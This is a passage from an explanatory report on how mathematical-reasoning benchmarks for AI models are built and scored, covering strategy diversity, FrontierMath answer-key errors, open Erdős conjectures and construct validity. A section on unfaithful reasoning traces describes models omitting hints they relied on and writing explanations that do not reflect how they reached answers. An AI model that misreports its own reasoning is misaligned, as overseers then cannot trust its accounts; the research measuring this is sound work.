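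Petrov and colleagues then asked 11 of the models for several distinct methods in one response. The average number of methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, but the models also made more errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown the fewest methods over four ordinary attempts, averaging 1.42, but gave the most when asked for several, averaging 3.05. DeepSeek-V3.2's average barely changed, from 2.26 to 2.32.

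How models ranked for variety when asked to vary their solutions had almost no correlation with how they ranked when not asked (0.07, where 1 means the same order). This supports the doubt about lists of strategies, which show what a model can produce on request but give little idea of how varied its solutions are otherwise.

On average, 24% of the models' correct solutions matched no human technique in the collection, and 31% of the human solutions matched no model's. In geometry, 47.3% of GPT-5.4's solutions were outside the human groups. Models often turn geometry problems into calculations with coordinates, trigonometry or complex numbers, so a problem meant to test classical geometric arguments may test algebra instead.

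### Using a requested technique

A more direct approach is to name the strategy and check whether the model can use it. ProofRank calls this *adaptivity*. Petrov and colleagues took techniques from human solutions and left out those that GPT-OSS-120B had used in its first attempt at the problem. This gave 445 problem-technique pairs from 237 problems. A model succeeds only if its solution is correct and makes substantial use of the requested technique.

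GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 90.8% of the pairs, GPT-5.4 on 77.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 75.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 52.1% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 27.2%. This ranking is close to the ranking by accuracy (correlation 0.89), as expected, since a failed solution also counts as a failure to adapt. Counting only the problems that a model can solve by a method it chooses would better isolate the effect of the request.

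Adaptivity also correlates strongly (0.90) with the ability to list methods on request. Neither requires a model to choose a strategy before it knows what will work. When the designer names the technique, the model does not have to choose one.

The results depend on GPT-OSS-120B's judgments, so Petrov and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of GPT-5.4 and settled the disagreements by hand. GPT-OSS-120B judged correctness accurately for 93.5% of 200 solutions. In ten of its 13 mistakes, it accepted an incomplete solution.

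On 100 correct solutions that were supposed to use a requested technique, it was right about whether they did 91% of the time. In the nine cases it got wrong, the model had tried the technique and abandoned it, or used it only for a minor step. The adaptivity scores are therefore probably a little too high.

There is no single correct way to group solutions by technique, so the researchers tested whether the judge was consistent. It grouped a full set of solutions and then a smaller selection from the same set. In 88.6% of cases, it made the same decision both times about whether to put a pair of solutions together. The researchers also inspected the groups and found them sensible. But a consistent judge can still divide techniques too finely or too coarsely. Moving one of four solutions into a new group raises the score from 0 to 0.81, far more than the difference between the models' averages.

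### What the written solution can hide

All these methods identify a strategy from what a model writes. Petrov and colleagues score only the final response, because users see it and the traces of closed models are unavailable. They would therefore not detect a model that finds an answer by brute force in its trace and then presents a pigeonhole proof. When the trace is available, researchers could label it separately from the final solution, but the trace may also leave out part of the process.

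Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. One way to test this is to put a clue to the answer in the prompt. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which models frequently gave the answer the clue suggested without mentioning the clue. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason did not mention hidden clues in roughly 40% of test cases. Similarly, a model might solve a contest problem by following a solution it has already learned, but write what looks like a new derivation.

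Another test is to alter a model's written reasoning and see whether its answer changes. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), the answer can stay the same after experimenters paraphrase the reasoning, cut it short or insert errors. In such cases the answer may depend only weakly on the written steps. Other work has found that models can settle on an answer long before they stop writing out their reasoning.

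*Opening the Black Box* (2026) attributes the mismatch to models processing information along many routes in parallel but writing their reasoning as a single sequence, so a written explanation can capture at most one route. To find √144, for example, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, calculate the root and match the question to similar ones. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, which gives this example, notes that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models. If larger models work the same way, there may be no single strategy that a model used to solve a problem.

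Unfaithful reasoning should be less common on hard problems, since *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites some studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. Even a faithful reasoning trace may not show whether the main idea came from memory.

Estimates of faithfulness also depend on the test. *Measuring AI Reasoning* points out that they can be substantially higher under other criteria, for example when researchers take more samples. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares a model's internal states with its visible text as the reasoning proceeds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the states and the text developed more similarly when the trace was faithful, especially near the end. Such methods need access to the model's internal states, and detecting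 an unfaithful trace falls well short of showing whether the model used a bijection or an extremal argument.

### Judging a proof as a proof

The validity of a written proof does not depend on how its author found it, and readers judge human proofs the same way. The pigeonhole proof about *S* is correct if each step follows from earlier ones, even if the model had memorized it or first found the answer by trying many sets.

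Graders can therefore say that a solution is a valid proof by contradiction, or that a model gave two different proofs, without assuming that the text is faithful. The studies by Yang and colleagues and by Petrov and colleagues support such claims. A claim about how the model found its proof needs further evidence, such as a perturbation that makes only one strategy fail or an experiment on the model's internal activity.

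## How are problems kept hard, and what do current scores show?

A benchmark can distinguish between models only if some of them fail, and models now routinely solve many problems that no model could solve in 2024. Designers first responded with stricter rules for writing problems. More recently, they have turned to problems that nobody has solved.

### The rules behind FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI required every problem to be new and unpublished, so that no model could have seen it. A program had to be able to check each answer, and the chance of guessing it without doing the mathematics had to be below 1%. Many answers are therefore very large numbers or complicated mathematical objects. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem and rated its difficulty.

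The rating covers the background knowledge a solver needs, the hours an expert would take to find the key idea, and the further hours needed to reach the answer. Kelly's proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem would rate high for the idea and low for the execution, while multiplying two 50-digit numbers by hand would be the reverse. Rating the two separately helps in testing strategy selection, but the hours are estimates for people, and a model trained on most of the literature may recall in seconds an idea that an expert would take days to find.

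The rules also do little to stop a model from reusing a known method. The 90-cube version of the cubes problem has a 40-digit answer that nobody could guess, but a model that has learned the formula can calculate it at once. Models can also still make informed guesses. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), a model can run code as it works and submits its answer as a short program. The model is asked for an explanation, but only the answer is scored.

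### When the answer key is wrong

Early checks on a random sample suggested that about one in 20 FrontierMath problems had an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a corrected version on 12 June and put the share of problems with errors at 42%.

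| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

A table of scores doesn't show whether a model lost a point because its reasoning failed or because the answer key was wrong. Suppose the cubes problem had asked for towers of height 7, and its author had, out of habit, put both leftover cubes back on top. The key would give 1260, although the right answer is 805. A model would then lose the point for working through the cases and get it for reusing the bijection formula.

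Wrong keys distort the results more as models improve. Suppose a third of the keys are wrong, the model does equally well on problems with right and wrong keys, and its answers never happen to match a wrong key. The results would then be:

| Problems the model really solves | Its score | Correct answers among its recorded failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 4% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 75% |

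The strongest model would seem to have stalled at 60%, and an analysis of its failures by problem type would mostly reflect the benchmark authors' mistakes.

Wrong answer keys may have affected an earlier estimate. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) found that the best model solved 29% of the problems in a single run, and that 57% had been solved at least once by some model. The estimate in the title assumed that the answer keys were right, but some of the problems that seemed out of reach probably had keys that no correct solution could match.

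The audit may have missed some errors. If a model makes the same mistake as a problem's author, it is unlikely to flag the answer key. The human review reduces this risk, though the original reviewers were also experts and had missed most of the errors.

### From 2% to 98%

At FrontierMath's launch, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. The highest score before the correction was 50%, by GPT-5.4 Pro, according to HLF Foundation's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Tier 4 has 43 problems, so the model missed one. On 12 September 2026, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the only Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved.

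Part of the rise comes from the corrected keys, so scores from before and after June are not directly comparable. Most of the rise must come from better models, because correcting fewer than half of the problems could not raise a score from 2% to 98%.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems and solutions, which could give its models an advantage. An earlier result shows no sign of one. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back (50%). That result is for a different model and the uncorrected problem set, so it does not show whether GPT-6 Astra had an advantage.

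A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so high that it can no longer separate them. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute saturation both to better models and to the likely presence of test problems in training data. A high score alone does not show how much each contributed.

### Problems with no known answer

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning benchmark as a set of text-only tasks with answers that are easy to grade. Human experts can solve the tasks in a few hours and do better than the models. The newsletter argues that a new benchmark has to give up at least one of these features. One option is to use problems that human experts have not solved either.

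*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes its problems from the many questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Bloom runs a website that catalogues them. From the 652 still open in August 2026, he chose those he considered the most interesting and difficult, provided that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark has 68 conjectures, each of which a model has to prove or disprove in Lean.

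When a benchmark requires a formal proof, its designers do not need to know the answer in advance. Epoch AI's earlier set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, requires a witness instead. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems do not fit that format because they require a general proof. A witness may also not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in the earlier set cannot be solved in the required form. A false conjecture does not cause this difficulty in the new benchmark, because a model can prove that it is false. In July 2026, Epoch AI removed two problems from the earlier set because their checking programs might not recognise a correct solution.

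The drawback is that a model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about points at unit distance. The ordinary proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. So this benchmark, like one with errors in its answer key, can make a model look worse at mathematics than it is.

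Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access but can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. The fixed list and budget address the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database in which 1% to 2% of earlier models' attempts on Erdős problems succeeded.

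Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, GPT-6 Astra settled three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

One of the five conjectures, made by Erdős in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which different selections always have different sums, and how small the largest number in such a set can be. Doubling each time gives 1, 2, 4, 8 for a set of four, but 3, 5, 6, 7 also works and has a largest number of only 7. Erdős conjectured that for a set of *n* numbers, the largest is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best examples before 2026 had brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small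 as one likes. It did this during the official test, but the result does not count towards its score because it cost $405 to produce.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs earlier that month. Most of the 17 were solved outside the test and its budget, so the total is not a score for any model. Such a benchmark can also lose usable problems quickly, because later models may learn the published solutions. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended, which would leave 51 if all 17 were excluded.

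### Expert graders and penalties for wrong answers

First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, uses batches of ten problems from mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians have already solved these problems but have not published the solutions. Models have to write ordinary proofs, which experts mark, so grading is not easy.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
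| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Grading | No formal grading | 30 experts | 30 experts, with negative marks |
| Best result | Public models failed nearly all the problems | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Cost of the best system | Not comparable | $3,200 | $1,888 |

The February batch was a pilot. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* uses the problem authors' comments to describe how the public models failed. Two of the failures resemble method reuse. On one question, the model reasoned correctly from a claim it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", but the claim is false in three dimensions, the case the question was about. On another, the model silently replaced the mathematical objects in the question with simpler ones and solved the resulting problem.

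In June, each submission went to two or three referees who did not know which system had written it. They accepted proofs with small, repairable flaws, as a journal would. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that some proofs were so close to this borderline that the best system could be credited with either six or seven problems. That system could consult a "council" of other models when it got stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, the model at its core, solved four or five problems on its own.

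The October batch introduced negative marks to discourage systems from submitting proofs that are probably wrong. For instance, if a correct proof earned one point and an incorrect proof lost one point, a system would gain on average only by submitting proofs that are more likely right than wrong. To score well under such a rule, a system must also judge its own work.

First Proof (2026) ran five systems for 24 hours each, without human help. ProofCouncil, which is built around GPT-6 Astra, solved nine problems for $1,888, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. Every problem had a correct solution from at least one system. The only system based on an open-weight model (Kimi K3) cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every submission.

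The referees also marked the writing and the citations. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions adequately credited earlier work, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average mark for exposition. Poor citations make it harder to tell which ideas in a model's solution came from the literature.

ProofCouncil and the OpenAI model each solved two more problems than in June, even though the limit on the length of the human proofs was higher. But the problems were new, and a difference of two problems out of ten could easily be due to chance, so the rise from 7 to 9 would be weak evidence of progress without the other results from 2026.

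### Open problems at the end of 2026

Those results are hard to dismiss. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted, which partly addresses Tao's complaint. It promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

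These results are not comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős conjectures because the problems and budgets differ, and because OpenAI published some of the results before it had Lean versions of the proofs.

On 20 November, *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, reported a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers is probably the most famous in mathematics, but a single result is not enough to estimate a success rate.

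Performance also remains uneven. Models from the same year still made elementary mistakes in long logical proofs, and in June the highest average score on *ComBench*'s olympiad combinatorics problems was only 65%.

### Do models only retrieve?

The Erdős results show that models can solve problems whose solutions are not in their training data, which refutes the strongest form of the claim that they only retrieve. Nobody had a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, and the models could not search the internet during the test. They also could not have succeeded by blind guessing, because Lean checks the whole proof.

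A weaker version of the claim is still possible, since models may solve new problems with techniques they have learned. GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, which dates from 1962, is an example. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some pairs, and a tree is a connected graph without cycles. According to the conjecture, a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 edges contains every tree with *k* points, provided *n* is at least *k*. For *k* = 3, the bound is *n*/2 and the only tree is a pair of edges that share a point. If no two edges shared a point, each edge would need two points of its own, so any graph with more than *n*/2 edges must contain such a pair.

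The proof uses double counting. Write the *n* points in some order, then choose a later point that has an edge to the first one. In how many ways can one do both? If the graph has *m* edges, the number is 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because each edge can supply the first point in two ways, its other end can take any of the *n* − 1 later positions, and the remaining points can fill the gaps in (*n* − 2)! ways. An argument by induction shows that if some tree with *k* points is missing from the graph, the number is at most (*k* − 2)*n*!. So

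2*m*(*n* − 1)! ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*!,

which simplifies to *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. A graph with more edges must therefore contain every tree with *k* points.

Double counting and induction are standard techniques, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". The hard part was deciding what to count, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than sixty years. Whether this was a new idea or a new use of an old one is partly a matter of definition. Adamczewski and Bloom say that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to existing methods, and that experts need time to judge how new a proof is.

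The model also found different arguments for the same result. It proved another of the conjectures, about the prime factors of sums, in all four of its attempts. On a first reading, Adamczewski and Bloom count three different arguments among the four proofs. They also find three among its six disproofs of a conjecture about colouring graphs. A model that had memorised one argument for each result would probably have repeated it.

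It is less clear from these results how the model chose a strategy. It may have picked double counting because of some feature of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, or it may have tried dozens of standard techniques until one worked. Both explanations would lead to the same finished proof, and both fit the fact that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only one of three attempts at this conjecture.

There is some evidence that persistence accounts for part of the success. In First Proof's June batch, one system solved a problem with a strategy the authors had rejected as too tedious. Howlett describes the models as good at finding obscure references and trying well-worn techniques on new problems. A person would have to choose techniques more carefully, because each attempt might take weeks.

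Researchers could investigate this by counting the abandoned attempts in the traces and labeling why the model gave each one up. Epoch AI has published transcripts of some of its runs. OpenAI released ten summaries of its model's reasoning, but these are less useful because they may leave out the failed attempts. Even full transcripts have the usual weaknesses of reasoning traces.

Other skills fall outside these tests. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* acknowledged that its tests could not show whether the model made interesting conjectures or applied techniques from one field to an apparently unrelated one. The Erdős benchmark does not test conjecture-making either, because it supplies the conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.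 A model may have had to find such lemmas to prove an open conjecture, but the score does not record this.

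## Do scores by problem type measure separate abilities?

When a benchmark reports a score for each problem type, a low score on extremal problems is not enough to show that a model is weak at extremal reasoning. Those problems may have been harder than the others or marked more strictly. Whether the score supports that conclusion depends on the test's *construct validity*, the degree to which it measures the ability its designers say it measures.

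Psychologists assess construct validity partly by checking whether a test's results agree with those of other tests of the same ability (*convergent* validity) and agree less with those of tests of different abilities (*discriminant* validity). *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, and 35.2% included a comparison with benchmarks of similar abilities. The paper recommends measuring each part of a composite ability separately. Scores by problem type are an attempt to do this, but reporting separate scores does not show that they measure separate abilities.

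### What would show a real weakness

Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's extremal problems and 80% of its contradiction problems. Three further findings would support the claim that it is weak at extremal reasoning:

- The gap persists on other sets of problems, written by other people.
- The gap survives when the two types are matched for difficulty and topic.
- The type score predicts results on new extremal problems better than the overall score does.

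The gaps found with ExtremBench and between *ComBench*'s categories have not passed these tests.

### How large a gap can chance produce?

If the problems are a random sample of their type, the 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* problems is roughly

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For a score of 60% on 20 problems, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.24/20) ≈ 0.21, or 21 points either way. On a much larger set, the same model might score from 39% to 81%.

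The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. For two types with 20 problems each and scores near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is 1.96 × √(0.24/20 + 0.24/20) ≈ 0.30, or 30 points. With scores of 60% and 80%, the margin is 28 points, so the 20-point gap could easily be due to chance.

On a benchmark that divides 100 problems into five equal categories, an overall score of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is enough to rank models roughly. But a model that is equally good at all five types would still have a gap between its best and worst categories of about 25 points on average, and of more than 40 points about one time in twenty. These gaps are so large because the reader picks the highest and lowest scores after seeing all five. *ComBench*'s smallest category has only seven problems, compared with 20 per category in this example.

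Attempting each problem several times makes a score less erratic, but it does not remove the uncertainty that comes from having few problems. Each category would need about 185 problems to reduce the margin of error on a difference between scores to 10 points. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Other explanations for a gap

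Adding more problems of each type does not help isolate separate abilities if the types differ in something besides strategy, such as difficulty. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, whatever their type. If 15 of 20 contradiction problems are easy but only 5 of 20 extremal problems are, its expected scores are 77.5% and 52.5%, a 25-point gap caused entirely by difficulty.

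Matching problems for difficulty by other models' success rates can hide a weakness that all the models share. If all models are weak at extremal arguments, an extremal problem that they solve as often as a contradiction problem is probably easier in other ways. Human success rates avoid this problem, though people and models may find different problems hard.

Topic is another confound, since a set of extremal problems may contain more combinatorics than a set of contradiction problems. Goudarzi and colleagues separated approach from topic by combining each approach with each topic.

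Scores also depend on the answer format. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest scores 50% on open questions but 62.5% on questions with four options. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gave models the same pattern puzzles in both formats. GPT-5 rose from 54% with multiple choice to 60.5% with open answers, while Claude fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast from 69% to 55.5%, which moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first.

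Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, treat guessing, familiarity and volume as distortions of test scores. Familiarity is a problem because a model may already have seen questions from a well-known source. Volume also affects scores because errors accumulate over a long exercise, as they do in chained problems, even when every step is easy.

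Grading can also differ by type. A designer can grade an extremal problem by its final value, which a model might guess, but someone has to read a proof by contradiction to grade it. When several strategies work, as in the problem about the set *S*, a score for one strategy also counts solutions that used another.

### A test case: LogiEval

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for four types of reasoning. Its benchmark, LogiEval, has 6,235 problems from exams such as the American law-school admission test and the Chinese civil-service exam. A language model proposed a type for each problem, and three people checked it. The table gives the number of problems of each type and the accuracy in per cent.

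| Model | Analogical (379) | Abductive (961) | Inductive (1,214) | Deductive (3,681) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.2 | 81.1 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6 | 77.3 | 81.5 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 83.1 | 86.9 | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| Grok 3 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 73.7 |
| o4-mini | 86.2 | 87.7 | 84.1 | 74.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 90.5 | 86.0 | 78.6 | 72.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 87.9 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 77.2 |

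Six of the seven models score lowest on deduction. Sampling error does not explain most of the gaps between induction and deduction, since the margin of error on the difference is only 2 to 3 points and Grok's gap, for example, is 11.9 points. Claude's gap of 1.8 points is within the margin.

Problem format might explain the differences between scores by reasoning type. Grok scored 88.2% on argument analysis, 77.8% on textual entailment (deciding whether a conclusion follows from a text) and 51.9% on syllogisms. These scores vary more than its scores by reasoning type. If the deductive problems are mostly entailment and syllogisms, and the inductive ones mostly argument analysis, format alone could produce the gap between them. Liu and colleagues report scores by type and by format, but not for each combination.

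The ranking also depends on the model. To find hard problems, Liu and colleagues gave the benchmark to a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, three times and kept the problems it usually got wrong. It failed 42% of the inductive problems but only 22% of the deductive ones. Grok's low deduction score may still reflect a real weakness in that model, but deduction is not the hardest type for every language model.

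The published totals do not quite match the scores by type. Weighting DeepSeek-R1's four scores by the number of problems in each type gives 79.4%, but its reported total is 81.4%, the highest of the seven. That discrepancy is larger than some of the gaps between types.

LogiEval includes human success rates from the exams, so researchers could match its problems for difficulty. Liu and colleagues compare people and models on some formats and at several levels of human success, but not by type of reasoning.

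### Do models' abilities separate at all?

Other researchers look for separate abilities in the correlations between tests. *Factor analysis* models these correlations using a few underlying quantities, called factors. If a single factor accounted for all the correlations, the correlation between two tests would be the product of their correlations with that factor. Tests that correlate 0.9 and 0.8 with the factor would then correlate 0.72 with each other.

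*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* applied this method to 156 models and ten widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was closely related to it. These benchmark scores therefore show little sign of separate abilities.

However, model size may produce much of this pattern. Vocabulary and running speed are different abilities, but among children aged 5 to 15 they would correlate because both increase with age. Kearns (2026) makes a similar argument about language models in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Across 4,395 models and 19 tasks, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and it was closely related to model size.

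Kearns then included size in the analysis and converted the scores to a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%. Instead of one dominant factor, the analysis now found three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the general factor had really reflected size. But using the new scale without including size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the change of scale seems to have split the factor. The number of abilities found therefore seems to depend partly on the statistical method.

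The three factors do not resemble Pólya's problem types either. The first mostly covers counting and reading simple formulas, the second combines logical deduction with recognising sarcasm, and the third covers keeping track of changes over many steps.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible factor structures on more than 4,000 models from the same public leaderboard. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark predicted held-out answers best, with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for separate factors alone. This small difference suggests that the benchmarks measure something in common and something specific to each, but a benchmark's own factor could reflect its format as easily as an ability. Many of the leaderboard's entries are also modified copies of a few base models, so they are not thousands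 of independent cases.

Factor analysis can find clearly separate abilities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that three factors were needed for eight safety benchmarks, since a single factor explained only 47% of the variation. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to do worse on a test of accepting harmless ones.

Ability categories developed for people may not suit models. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models tasks from human cognitive testing. The working-memory tasks correlated with each other at an average of 0.317 in people but 0.076 in models, and unreliable measurement does not explain the difference. Some other pairs of tasks correlated more strongly in models than in people. Extremal reasoning might therefore not be a distinct skill in a language model, even if it is one among olympiad contestants.

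All these studies compare whole benchmarks or broad tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) divides "reasoning" into several skills but leaves analysis of individual problems to later work. To find out whether extremal arguments and proofs by contradiction depend on different abilities, researchers would need results from many models on problems labelled by strategy and balanced for topic and format.

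### Rating what each problem demands

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe, rates how much each problem demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, several kinds of knowledge, and volume. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. They used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 problems from 20 benchmarks, then tested 15 models on them.

A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues use only problems whose demands on the other scales are no higher than their demand on that one. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Unlike factors, these estimates do not change when more models are compared.

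The ratings show that many test problems require several abilities. Civil-service exam questions meant to measure logical reasoning also place considerable demands on nearly every other ability rated. LogiEval draws on the same kind of exam, so its scores by problem type may partly reflect comprehension and knowledge.

ADeLe provides some evidence of separate abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length mainly raised other abilities, such as logical and quantitative reasoning, even in fairly small models. This suggests that knowledge is separate from reasoning, but it doesn't show that reasoning strategies are separate from each other. ADeLe puts induction and analogy on a single scale, for learning and abstraction, and ratings on that scale correlate above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. It has no scale for contradiction or extremal arguments.

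The demand ratings also predict which problems a model will solve. The predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The average score, weighted towards the more accurate models, was 0.84 on familiar kinds of problem, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the question did equally well on familiar kinds but worse on new ones. Claims about problem types lack this sort of evidence. However, Zhou and colleagues got comparable predictions from only six scales, so the results do not show that all 18 abilities are separate.

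According to the *ADELE technical blog*, ADELE defines a moderate number of abilities in advance and assumes that all cognitive tasks draw on them. A follow-up, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), examines propensities, or what a system tends to do. The difference between ability and tendency also matters for strategies, since a model that relies on brute force may still be capable of the shorter argument.

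### Do different problems need different behaviour?

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, examined how models reason on different kinds of problem. They drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, in four groups:

- four properties that valid reasoning should have, such as logical coherence;
- five ways of monitoring and directing one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy;
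- seven ways of organising information, such as by cause or in a hierarchy;
- twelve operations, such as decomposition, abstraction and working backward.

GPT-4.1 marked these elements in 171,485 reasoning traces from 17 models. The researchers also collected 54 traces from 18 people who thought aloud. They sorted the problems into 13 types, including factual recall, algorithms, design problems and dilemmas.

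Models used a wide range of reasoning elements on well-defined problems but fewer on open-ended ones, even though successful traces on open-ended problems tended to contain a wider range. Some common elements had little connection with success. For instance, models often tried to keep their reasoning consistent but failed to act on the contradictions they found.

In a comparison of 30 traces, people showed awareness of their own knowledge more often than models (49% against 19%) and used abstraction more often (54% against 36%). One problem was to explain why dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A participant took 166 tokens to explain that both corners have the same colour, while each domino covers one square of each colour. DeepSeek-R1 used 7,632 tokens and at one point wrote that the colours alternate along the diagonal, which is false. It ended by arguing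 that the numbers of black and white squares were balanced but that another parity was not, although that parity determines a square's colour.

These results suggest that different problem types benefit from different behaviour, but grading is a confound. GPT-4o compared each model's response with the known answer if there was one, and with a response by Claude Sonnet 4.5 if the problem was open-ended. Scores on dilemmas ranged from about 3% to 99% depending on the model, which makes them hard to compare with scores on algorithms.

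Kargupta and colleagues also turned the patterns in successful traces into instructions for each problem type. With these instructions, accuracy on dilemmas rose by up to 60% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 80%. Two weaker models lost more than half their accuracy on algorithmic problems. Every model fell to 0% on design problems, and the researchers left those problems out of the results.

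The choice of problems could explain part of this pattern. Each model received about 50 problems of each type, half of which it had previously solved and half of which it had failed, so every model started at about 50%. If a model solves each problem 80% of the time, its score would rise to about 80% on a second attempt, even without the instructions. If it solves each one 30% of the time, its score would fall to about 30%. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would make the effect smaller, but it would still favour strong models over weak ones. A second attempt without the instructions would show how much the instructions themselves contributed.

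### What type scores are good for

A score for one problem type can be useful even if it does not measure a separate ability. If a model fails most of the extremal problems in a set, a developer knows which solutions to read, and these may reveal a common mistake. Bean and colleagues report that sorting models' errors on grade-school word problems helped researchers improve later models.

Developers may still be able to use targeted training to improve one ability alone, even when abilities are highly correlated. The correlations come from existing models, which mostly gained several abilities together as they got larger. In Goudarzi and colleagues' experiments, training on a single approach raised scores on problems with the same approach in a different topic.

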